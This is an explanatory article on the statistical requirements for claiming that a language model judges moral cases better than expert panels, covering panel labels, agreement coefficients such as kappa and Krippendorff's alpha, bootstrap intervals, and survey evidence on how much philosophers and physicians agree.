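# What it takes, statistically, to claim that an AI model's moral judgment beats an expert panel's

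## What could it mean to say that a model judges moral cases better than experts?

Since about 2020, researchers have been testing how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, judge moral questions. They usually give a model a set of short cases and compare its verdicts with people's. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 such papers in *Beyond Verdicts* and found that 52 (75%) scored the model against a reference standard, ranging from crowdworkers' labels to expert judgments. Some researchers now rank the models above people. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff credits them with "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations", though he goes on to compare them with "an average human", not an ethicist.

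The claim that a model judges moral cases better than experts is hard to check when the experts disagree. Suppose a dying man has old gambling debts, and his brother promises never to tell the man's wife about them. A year after the funeral, the widow asks the brother whether her husband gambled. Of five ethicists who read the case, three say he should tell her and two say he should keep the promise.

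The case is an *item*, a single question that the model and the people all judge. Each ethicist is a *rater*, and the five form a *panel*. Combining their votes gives the *panel label*, which here is "tell her" by majority (for ratings on a scale, researchers usually take the average). The *hidden correct answer*, which nobody can look up, is what the man ought to do, if there is a fact about that.

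### Why the panel split

One possible reason is random noise. Perhaps an ethicist misread a line or was tired, and would answer differently next month. One changed vote would change the label to "keep the promise". Larger panels reduce this noise because independent errors tend to cancel out.

Shared error is harder to correct and to detect. Perhaps the wording of the case misled three of the five experts in the same way, or the three learned the same bad argument in graduate school. More raters with the same training would repeat the mistake, and if all five had made it, there would be no disagreement to reveal it.

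It is also possible that nobody made a mistake. Three of the ethicists give more weight to the widow's claim to the truth, and two give more to the promise. All five read carefully and would answer the same way next year. This is a legitimate difference of values, and statistics cannot settle whether it leaves room for a single correct answer.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put these possibilities into one formula. On an underlying scale that fixes how likely each answer is, they write rater $i$'s response to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

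$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the item's true value and $\beta_j$ is its difficulty, which can push every rater the same way. The term $\rho_i$ is a rater's lasting tendency, such as strictness, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a temporary lapse. For value-laden questions, they replace $\mu_j$ with $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is a stable difference in what rater $i$ thinks the right answer is.

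A vote count cannot separate these terms, but asking the raters again helps. Chew and colleagues used a data set on logic rather than morals, in which four raters judged how pairs of sentences relate and then, two months later, reviewed the pooled answers without knowing who had given which. They analyzed the same original labels under two definitions of error. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, items differed more in how many errors they drew (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than raters did in how many they made (0.30). When it meant an answer that the same rater later rejected, the standard deviation fell to 0.05 for items and rose to 1.19 for raters.

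### What a model can be scored on

The most ambitious target is the hidden correct answer, which is what most people would understand by "better moral judgment". Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) call it the oracle label in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*. They distinguish the probability that a model matches the oracle from the probability that it matches the raters' combined label, and complain that the two are conflated in many benchmarks.

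The panel's consensus is a more modest target, but researchers can observe it. A high score shows that the model predicts what the majority of this panel will answer, which can be useful but is a different skill from judging well. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with arithmetic, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

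Consensus can also hide a defensible minority view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules gave no guidance, one examiner worked from a different but coherent reading of the task, which none of the models reproduced. Anyone who picked a grading model by its agreement with those examiners would get the majority reading without deliberately choosing it.

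A model can instead aim to match the whole distribution of expert opinion. For the widow's question, the right output would then be 60% "tell her" and 40% "keep the promise". This kind of target is called a *soft label*. A model that matches the majority doesn't necessarily match the distribution. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models agreed with people on dilemmas where people largely agreed with each other, but were less able to reproduce the spread of views where people did not.

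### Whom the model has to beat

A claim that a model is "better than experts" must also specify which experts. The easiest to beat is the *average member*, meaning a panel member picked at random. The best member is harder to beat. The panel's combined answer is usually better than the average member's, since some of the noise cancels, but it may or may not be better than the best member's. The model could also be compared with ethicists in general, of whom the five panelists are only a sample. If 55% of all ethicists would keep the promise, the majority of a random panel of five would still choose "tell her" about 41% of the time.

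Reports of superhuman performance have often been vague about which humans the model was compared with. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how well-known language-understanding benchmarks calculated their "human baseline". One task averaged individual people's scores, while several others used the majority vote of five people. The reading test SQuAD1.1 scored one person's answer against the other people's answers, which probably made humans look worse than they are. Declerck and colleagues want individual answers to be published so that readers can calculate the best and worst raters' scores. General scales of AI ability do specify the comparison group. For example, the scale in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) runs from the 50th percentile of skilled adults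 through the 90th and 99th to outperforming everyone.

The choice of target and the choice of opponent interact, as a longer version of the example shows. Suppose the five ethicists judge nine more two-answer dilemmas, and each of the ten has a correct answer known only to a referee. Ethicist A gets nine right, B and C get seven each, and D and E get six each. The majority is right on eight. It is wrong on two cases that split 3–2, one of which is the widow's, where the man should not have told her. It is right on a third 3–2 split and on seven cases that split 4–1.

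The comparison also includes three models. A majority-copier always returns the panel label. An always-right model always returns the answer in the drawer. A spread-matcher reports the panel's split and, when it must give a single answer, draws one at random in those proportions. The last column of the table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the share a judge gives to an answer and the share of the panel that chose it. A single answer counts as 100%, so answering only "tell her" misses by 40 points.

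| Judge | Correct answers (of 10) | Matches with panel label (of 10) | Gap from the panel's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 7.0 | 7.4 | 37 |
| Best member (A) | 9 | 7 | 36 |
| Panel's combined answer | 8 | 10 | 26 |
| Majority-copier | 8 | 10 | 26 |
| Always-right model | 10 | 8 | 30 |
| Spread-matcher (on average) | 7.0 | 7.4 | 0 |

The always-right model beats every opponent on correctness but loses to the majority-copier on agreement with the panel label. The majority-copier matches the panel label more often than any individual ethicist does, but ethicist A is right more often than the majority-copier. The spread-matcher describes expert opinion perfectly but judges no better than an ethicist picked at random. Among the ethicists, D and E match the panel label most often, eight times each, but they are the two least accurate, so a study that chose the best member by agreement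 with the panel would pick one of them.

The same problem arises in *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which had two experts and two language models rate emotional-support replies. On the scale the experts found hardest, they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.40 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, with 1 as perfect). The models agreed with the average of the two experts at 0.63 to 0.72 across all three scales. The paper warns against reading the higher figures as a win for the models, because averaging smooths out each expert's quirks and makes the average easier to agree with than either expert.

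### Experts who answer and people who grade

So far the panel has supplied the answers, which makes it a *reference panel*. Researchers treat its judgments as the standard and count how often the model matches them. In a variant, experts supply a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should make. *MoReBench* (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy for this purpose.

A model graded against an expert rubric gets no credit for a good point that the experts left out. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had models write rubrics for the same dilemmas and found 2.26 times as many points unique to the models' rubrics as points unique to the philosophers'. A language model helped with that count, and Zhu and Lazar concede that some of the extra points may not be moral considerations. They also observe that no philosopher took the test the models took, so nobody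 can tell whether a score of 60% is below, at or above human level.

Members of a *grading panel* instead see finished answers, ideally without knowing who wrote them, and rate them or pick the better of two. Kilov and colleagues recruited about 590 members of the public for each of two experiments and showed them pairs of answers to the same case. They analysed the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, in which each source of answers has a strength $\beta$ and the log-odds of source $i$ beating source $j$ equal $\beta_i - \beta_j$. The strength of OpenAI's GPT-4o at identifying the morally relevant features of familiar cases was 0.33 higher than that of lay respondents, which amounts to winning about 58% of comparisons with them.

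The two designs need different statistics because they have different weaknesses. With a reference panel, the raters' disagreement limits how high any score can go. With a grading panel, a model can quite easily score above an expert, because the expert's answers are graded too, but the result is only as reliable as the graders' ability to recognise a better answer. In the second of these experiments, professional philosophers also wrote answers, and the graders did not prefer them to lay people's, even though the researchers had picked the best of three philosophers' answers for each case. Philosophers may be no better at this, or the graders may have been unable to recognise the better answers.

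The same doubt applies to the best-known comparison with a single ethicist. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the New York Times. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and scored the model higher on nearly everything except nuance. These ratings measure only perceived expertise. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in Scientific American that a crowd worker reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time.

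Graders can also have relevant experience. In a pilot study from *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people with knowledge of ethical decision-making compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's on 20 dilemmas. The researchers first showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that differences in style would not drive the choice.

### If the panel is not the truth

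Treating the panel's label as the truth gives the panel a score of 100% by construction, so a model can at best tie with it. Every disagreement counts as an error by the model, even on the two dilemmas above where the always-right model was right and the majority was wrong. Xu and colleagues write that using human labels as ground truth "implicitly assumes the superiority of the human". Dropping that assumption removes the limit, but the comparison then needs another standard for scoring the model and the panel.

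Another expert could decide whether the model or the panel is right. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) asked an independent specialist to review social-media posts in which models had found much more moral content than human annotators had. The specialist sided with the models in most cases, which is decent evidence that the annotators missed some moral content. But the specialist did not review posts in which the annotators had found much more than the models, and a second specialist might disagree with the first.

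Consistency can be tested without a standard for which verdicts are correct. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether the moral features a model identifies stay the same under changes that should make no moral difference. Failing such a test counts against a model, but passing is weaker evidence in its favor, because a model can be consistently wrong. Other researchers examine the reasons behind verdicts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) finds that models and people often reach the same verdict on different moral grounds. Judging which grounds are better requires a standard, as judging verdicts does.

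Xu and colleagues keep the fallible labels as evidence and add assumptions about how raters' mistakes are related. If those assumptions hold, this is enough to show that a model is more accurate than the average panel member. Their argument presupposes that every item has a correct answer, but Snoswell and colleagues think that moral questions on which reasonable people disagree often don't have one.

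## What do kappa, alpha and other agreement measures tell us?

Studies that compare models with people often report how well the people agreed, because researchers can count how often raters give the same answer but can't look up the correct answer to a moral case. Readers tend to take high agreement as a sign that the panel is a sound standard.

The simplest measure is *pairwise agreement*, the share of items on which two raters, picked at random, give the same answer. Five ethicists make ten pairs. When they split 3–2, as they did over the widow's question, four of the pairs agree (three within the majority and one within the minority). When they split 4–1, six pairs agree. The panel in the earlier example split 3–2 on three dilemmas and 4–1 on seven, so its pairwise agreement is (3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.6)/10 = 0.54.

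Some agreement between raters arises by chance. Two raters who tossed coins would agree on half of all two-answer items. Chance agreement is higher when one answer is much more common than the other. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* describes two raters who each assign items at random, putting 95% in the same category, and so agree on 90.5% of all items.

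### Kappa for two raters and for many

The usual correction compares the observed agreement, $A_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $A_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

The denominator is the maximum possible agreement above chance, and the numerator is the agreement above chance that the raters actually reached. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

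*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two raters choosing among unordered answers. The agreement expected by chance is calculated from how often each rater gives each answer: $A_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$, where $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of items to which the first and second raters give answer $k$.

Suppose two ethicists judge 100 dilemmas and agree on 85, with both answering "permissible" on 80 and "wrong" on 5. Of the 15 disagreements, only the first ethicist says "permissible" on 8 and only the second does on 7. The first therefore says "permissible" 88 times and the second 87 times, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.7812. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.7812)/(1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31.

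Suppose instead that the 85 agreements split 43 "permissible" to 42 "wrong", with the disagreements still 8 to 7. The chance term falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.70.

The correction matters for models too. A program that answered "permissible" to everything would match the first ethicist on 88 dilemmas in the lopsided set and the second on 87. That is more often than the two ethicists match each other, but the program's kappa with either would be zero.

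*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to larger panels. It needs the same number of answers for every item, though they need not come from the same people. If $n_{ik}$ of the $c$ raters give item $i$ the answer $k$, and there are $N$ items, then

$$A_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)}{c(c-1)}, \qquad A_e = \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of all answers, from all raters together, that are $k$. Suppose each of the five ethicists' ten dilemmas asks whether an act is permissible or wrong, and the two answers are equally common overall. Chance agreement is then 0.50, and the panel's Fleiss' kappa is only (0.54 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.08.

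Pooling the answers changes the result when one rater is stricter than another. If the second ethicist had said "wrong" in all 15 disagreements of the lopsided set, Cohen's kappa would rise from 0.31 to 0.35, because two people with such different habits agree less often by chance. The pooled version would stay at 0.31. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling when researchers want to know whether other raters would reproduce the labels. They think Cohen's version can help researchers decide how far to trust the answers on which two particular raters agree. In their example, a "buy" recommendation is better evidence when it comes from an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst than when it comes from two optimists.

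### Missing ratings, ordered scales and numbers

Both kappas, in their basic form, count every disagreement as equally bad. That is wasteful if ethicists rate acts from 1 ("clearly wrong") to 5 ("clearly permissible"), since a 1 and a 2 are nearly the same verdict. *Krippendorff's alpha* allows for degrees of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average distance between two answers to the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two answers drawn from the whole pool regardless of item. The researcher chooses the distance to suit the scale. For unordered answers it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numbers it is the squared difference, so a 1 and a 2 are 1 apart while a 1 and a 5 are 16 apart. For ranks, it depends on how many of the panel's answers lie between the two.

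Alpha can also be computed when some answers are missing. An item with $m$ answers contributes every pair of those answers, each with weight $1/(m-1)$, so that every answer counts once. An item with a single answer drops out. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through a grid of four raters and twelve items, with seven of the 48 answers missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the answers are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers. The difference can be much larger. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five people judged, on a four-step scale, how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a candidate's chances. Alpha was 0.76 with the steps treated as ordered and 0.48 with them treated as unrelated. A reported alpha is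 therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also states which distance between answers it used.

The *intraclass correlation* is the usual choice for numerical ratings. It is the reliability of a single rater, meaning the share of the variation in individual ratings that reflects real differences between items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} \approx \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

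The right-hand side is the estimate from data with $k$ ratings per item. $MS_W$ is the average variance among the ratings of one item, and $MS_B$ is $k$ times the variance of the items' averages. For example, three ethicists might rate a set of acts whose average ratings have a variance of 2, with an average variance of 1.5 among the ratings of each act. $MS_B$ is then 3 × 2 = 6, and the estimate is (6 − 1.5)/(6 + 2 × 1.5) = 0.5. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) reports a reliability of 0.59 for one person's ratings in WordSim-353, a test in which 13 people rated how similar pairs of words are. The average of all 13 ratings is more reliable.

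Some versions of the intraclass correlation ignore constant differences in strictness between raters. If one ethicist always rates acts two points more harshly than another, their ratings are perfectly consistent but never agree. Hayes and Krippendorff criticize Cronbach's alpha for the same reason. It measures consistency, and its name makes it easy to confuse with Krippendorff's alpha.

### When almost every answer is the same

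The two sets of 100 dilemmas had identical raw agreement but very different kappas because of the *prevalence problem*. When nearly all the answers are "permissible", chance alone produces a lot of agreement, which leaves little room for raters to exceed it. The intraclass correlation has a similar problem. If the acts barely differ in how wrong they are, $\sigma^2_{\text{items}}$ is small and so is the coefficient, even when the raters give similar scores.

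Some statisticians consider this a defect and have proposed replacements. A coefficient called S treats every available answer as equally likely by chance. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) lists Kilem Gwet's AC1 as one of the measures that are more robust to lopsided data. With two answers, AC1's chance term is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pooled share of one answer, so it shrinks as the answers become more lopsided.

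| Measure | Agreements split 80 to 5 | Agreements split 43 to 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| S | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AC1 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

So the choice of coefficient determines whether the lopsided set looks worse than the balanced one, the same or better. S also has the weakness that it rises when the questionnaire offers more answers, even if nobody uses them. A third answer that neither ethicist chose would have raised S from 0.70 to 0.775.

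Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa. Raters who don't distinguish between cases at all can still agree often when one answer dominates, so they should be judged on whether they agree on the rare answer. Artstein and Poesio show that when one of two possible answers is rare, kappa is close to the proportion of one rater's rare answers that the other rater shares. In the lopsided set, the first ethicist calls 12 acts wrong and the second agrees on only 5 of them. That seems like poor agreement about which acts are wrong, which the 0.85 figure doesn't show.

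A researcher can avoid most of the argument by publishing the full table of answers, or at least the agreement on each answer. Here the agreement is 2 × 5/(12 + 13) = 0.40 for "wrong" and 2 × 80/(88 + 87) = 0.91 for "permissible". Choosing cases so that both answers are common also helps, but the resulting kappa describes that mix of cases and may not carry over to everyday ones. For the same reason, kappas from different sets of dilemmas are not comparable.

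### Where the customary cut-offs come from

Researchers usually judge a coefficient against a published scale. The best known, from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), labels kappas below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect".

In Landis and Koch's worked example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted the same patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. To describe such values consistently, Landis and Koch divided the kappa scale into named ranges. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that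 one example. They set no minimum, but Wong and colleagues report that publication now typically requires about 0.6, on Landis and Koch's authority.

Krippendorff's thresholds became standards in much the same way. Artstein and Poesio trace them to his 1980 book on content analysis, which treated values above 0.8 as good and allowed tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. A 1996 paper by Jean Carletta introduced these figures to computational linguistics, where researchers adopted them as targets. Artstein and Poesio note that the original wording about 0.67 was "highly tentative and cautious", and that by 2004 Krippendorff was calling even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, in the ATLAS.ti software manual, gives his 2019 advice to reject data below 0.667 and to accept data at 0.800 or above in most cases. The University of York's *Assessing agreement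 using Cohen's kappa* gives no general standard, because what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used.

The balanced set's kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but supports only tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule. Neither scale suits tasks on which people naturally disagree. Wong and colleagues cite values of 0.2 to 0.4 for judging whether online comments are toxic, and 0.3 to 0.5 for users' preferences between products. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace a human rater, and they recommend using it wherever human agreement is at least 0.2. That minimum is sensible for their purpose, since a model cannot preserve a shared signal that the raters lack, but agreement that low would be a very weak basis for calling the raters' answers correct.

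### Why high agreement does not establish accuracy

On a two-answer dilemma with a correct answer, exactly one rater is right if two raters disagree, and both are right or both are wrong if they agree. The average accuracy of two raters with raw agreement $a$ can therefore lie anywhere from $(1-a)/2$ to $(1+a)/2$. For the ethicists who agree on 85 dilemmas out of 100, the range is 7.5% to 92.5%, whatever their kappa. More agreement widens the range, and at a kappa of 1 it runs from 0% to 100%, because two raters who give identical answers could be right every time or wrong every time.

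Narrowing the range requires assumptions about the two ethicists' errors. If they were equally accurate, were right more often than wrong, and erred independently, 85% agreement would imply that each is right about 92% of the time. This calculation doesn't hold if they tend to make the same errors.

Krippendorff writes in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that evidence of replicability (whether other raters would produce the same data) is weaker than evidence of accuracy. Researchers usually settle for replicability because they rarely have a trusted standard to measure accuracy against. He also lists practices that raise agreement without improving the data, such as recruiting close acquaintances, letting raters discuss the instructions and settling doubtful cases by consensus. Such practices could inflate agreement on a panel of colleagues from one philosophy department, or on a panel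 that met to discuss the cases.

Low agreement doesn't show that a panel is inaccurate either. The five ethicists in the running example have a Fleiss' kappa of 0.08, a level most journals would reject, yet their majority is right on eight dilemmas out of ten.

All this also applies when one of the raters is a model. Suppose a model has a kappa of 0.80 with each of two ethicists, whose kappa with each other is 0.70. The model is more typical of the group than either ethicist. It may be more accurate than they are, or it may only repeat the errors they share. No cut-off for kappa or alpha can distinguish these two cases, so none can support a claim that the model judges better than the ethicists.

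### How precise is the coefficient?

Papers sometimes report that agreement was significantly better than chance. This is a weak claim, since trained raters who barely beat chance would be useless as a standard. A confidence interval is more informative, and researchers usually calculate one with the *bootstrap*, which reuses the data to imitate repeating the study.

To calculate an interval for the two ethicists' kappa, a researcher draws 100 dilemmas at random from the original 100, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher recalculates kappa, repeats the process several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. The interval runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.84 for the balanced set and from roughly 0.04 to 0.56 for the lopsided set. The second interval is wider because kappa for that set depends heavily on the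 five acts that both ethicists called wrong.

Hayes and Krippendorff also estimate the probability that the true alpha is below a chosen minimum. For the newspaper data, their 95% interval was 0.71 to 0.81, and the probability was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and about 95% for a minimum of 0.80. The interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because their method resamples pairs of answers rather than whole articles, and pairs from the same article overlap.

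Resampling the dilemmas accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of dilemmas. If the claim is about ethicists in general, the researcher should resample the raters too, keeping each person's answers together. When a rater is drawn twice, the two copies should not be compared with each other, because their identical answers would inflate agreement. Resampling raters doesn't work with only two ethicists, and with five it gives only a rough estimate of the uncertainty.

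Omar and colleagues handle data in which different people rated different items. Each round of their bootstrap resamples the items and picks a fixed number of human answers to each, without replacement. This is practical for crowdsourced data, where researchers often don't know who gave which answer. But it cannot account for one unusually strict person having affected many items.

### Do two panels agree with each other?

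Resampling cannot add kinds of rater that the panel never included. Wong and colleagues tested how much this matters by having people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur label the emotions in the same videos of faces, with the same instructions. For "contemplation", kappa was 0.05 in Mexico City, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur. A bootstrap on one city's data would not have shown this variation between cities.

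They propose *cross-replication reliability*, which measures agreement between two panels that judge the same items. Every pair consists of one rater from panel $X$ and one from panel $Y$:

$$\kappa_x = 1 - \frac{d_o(X,Y)}{d_e(X,Y)}, \qquad \text{normalized } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{\kappa_X\,\kappa_Y}}$$

Here $d_o$ is the average disagreement of such pairs on the same item, and $d_e$ is their average disagreement when each rater's answer comes from an item drawn at random. Raters who disagree within their own panel will also disagree with the other panel, so the normalized version divides by the two panels' internal agreement, $\kappa_X$ and $\kappa_Y$. A value near 1 means the panels differ no more than two samples of the same population would.

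| Emotion and panels | Within first panel | Within second panel | Between panels | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness (Mexico City, Budapest) | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment (Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur) | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe (Mexico City, Budapest) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

Raters agree about sadness both within and across the two cities. On contentment, each city's raters agree reasonably well among themselves but no better than chance with the other city's. On awe, the panels look similar after correcting for the high disagreement within each, but the corrected figure of 0.69 is a ratio of two small numbers and therefore imprecise. Wong and colleagues say that the behavior of both measures in large samples still needs study.

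The contentment result is the worrying one for a test of moral judgment. Ethicists from one tradition could agree well with each other and hardly at all with ethicists from another, and a study with a single panel would not detect the disagreement. A model that closely matched one panel would look expert or incompetent depending on which panel the researchers recruited. Having a second, separately recruited panel judge even a random subset of the dilemmas would reveal the problem.

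## How much do ethicists and other trained judges agree?

The largest source of evidence is a 2020 opinion survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. The survey asked philosophers around the world up to 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,785 people, about 23% of those invited, completed it. They came from every specialism, so the figures describe philosophers in general, not only ethicists.

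One question was the standard trolley case, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 63% of respondents favored switching and 13% favored not switching. PhilPapers' *Trolley problem* page reports that about 8% were undecided, 6% thought there was no fact of the matter and 5% found the question too unclear. A few combined the two answers or wrote in their own, and the most frequent words in the written answers were "permissible" and "depends". A study that forced a choice would have counted all these people as favoring one side or the other, including the 6% who deny that there is a correct answer.

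The table shows the share of respondents who chose only the named answer. The last column shows the pairwise agreement among those respondents, leaving out everyone who combined answers or took neither side.

| Question | Share choosing each answer | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First-trimester abortion | Permissible 81%, impermissible 13% | 76% |
| Trolley case | Switch 63%, don't switch 13% | 72% |
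| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75%, permissible 18% | 69% |
| Human genetic engineering | Permissible 64%, impermissible 19% | 64% |
| Footbridge case | Don't push 56%, push 22% | 60% |
| Eating animals | Meat and animal products permissible 47%, only animal products 24%, neither 17% | 40% |
| Normative theory | Virtue ethics 25%, consequentialism 21%, deontology 20% | 34% |

In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The same number of lives are at stake as in the trolley case, but most philosophers are against intervening, and they agree with each other less.

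The last row concerns general theories of whether good character, good consequences, or duties and rights make acts right. With three answers, pairwise agreement cannot fall much below 33%, so philosophers who picked a single theory disagreed almost as much as they could. They agreed far more about abortion and the trolley problem. People with different theories often reach the same verdict, so a panel split on theory can still produce a fairly clear panel label.

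The agreement looks more modest when corrected for chance. If the questions on abortion, capital punishment and genetic engineering were treated as a three-item test, Fleiss' kappa would be about 0.37.

Bioethicists show a similar mixture of agreement and disagreement. *Bioethicists Today* (2024) surveyed 824 of them in the United States. The survey's team reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that 87% considered abortion permissible and 82% would allow parents to select embryos to avoid a somewhat painful medical condition. According to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, respondents were more divided on medical aid in dying and on paying blood donors. The survey also found that bioethicists' general moral commitments predicted their views on particular issues. Pure noise would not produce that pattern, so at least some of the disagreement is systematic.

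### When the order of the cases changes the verdict

A survey in which each philosopher answers each question once measures how much philosophers differ from each other, but not how often one philosopher would answer differently if the question were reworded or came after another case.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated two cases about a runaway boxcar on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was Switch, a version of the trolley case. In the other, the agent saved five people either by pushing a man into the boxcar's path or by pulling a lever that dropped him there.

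Across all participants, Switch averaged a rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. People who had just condemned the pushing or dropping tended to judge Switch more harshly. The order affected philosophers about as much as the others.

The order also changed whether people saw a moral difference between the two cases. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when Switch came first, but 56% did when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The apparently larger effect among ethicists was only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence that specializing in ethics makes people more suggestible, but there is no sign that specializing protects them from order effects.

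Wording had an even larger effect. Participants read that a disaster was expected to kill, say, 800 people, and chose between two programs. One would certainly save 200. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Half of the participants read the same options described by how many would die. When this was the first such scenario they saw, 79% of philosophers took the gamble in the "die" version and 32% in the "saved" version, compared with 83% and 43% of non-philosophers.

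Each participant saw only one version of a given scenario, so nobody can tell which individuals would have answered differently with the other version. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman assigned the versions at random, so the gap between the two groups gives a lower bound on how many would have. A gap of 47 points means that, apart from sampling error, at least 47% of the philosophers would have chosen differently with the other wording. By the same reasoning, at least 30% of the ethics specialists would have changed their view on whether the two boxcar cases were equivalent.

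To try to eliminate the effects, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider other variants and descriptions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues, or among those who said they already had a stable opinion. Of the few philosophers who claimed both expertise and a stable opinion on framing effects, 24 of 28 took the gamble in the "die" version, compared with 8 of 19 in the "saved" version.

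A possible defense of the philosophers is that they read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option more attractive in that version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the preference should then have persisted in the second scenario, which had similar wording. But the gap between versions nearly vanished there, with 60% of all participants taking the gamble in the "die" version and 56% in the "saved" version. A fairer reservation is that Schwitzgebel and Cushman deliberately used famous cases known to produce such effects, so an ordinary clinical vignette might be less sensitive to wording.

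This kind of instability may not show up in an agreement coefficient. If every member of a large panel of these philosophers read the "die" version, the panel label would be "gamble" and pairwise agreement would be about 67%. If they all read the "saved" version, the label would be the opposite and agreement would be about 56%. If half the panel read each version, agreement would fall to about 51%, close to the 50% expected by chance. When all raters see the same wording in the same order, inconsistency within each expert becomes an error they all share. Randomizing the order and varying the wording would expose it as disagreement.

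### Twenty-five physicians and fifty dilemmas

Most trained panels in recent research consist of physicians. In the most detailed study, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues built ValuePrism, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas. Each describes a patient and two possible recommendations. In one dilemma, a very premature baby has severe bleeding in the brain, and the parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue. The physician must either place a new line and keep the baby on the ventilator or remove the breathing tube and give comfort care.

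Twenty-five physicians practicing in the United States judged all 50 cases, without seeing each other's answers. Fleiss' kappa was 0.244. The order of the two options was random, so chance agreement should be close to 50%, which means that two physicians picked at random agreed on about 62% of the cases.

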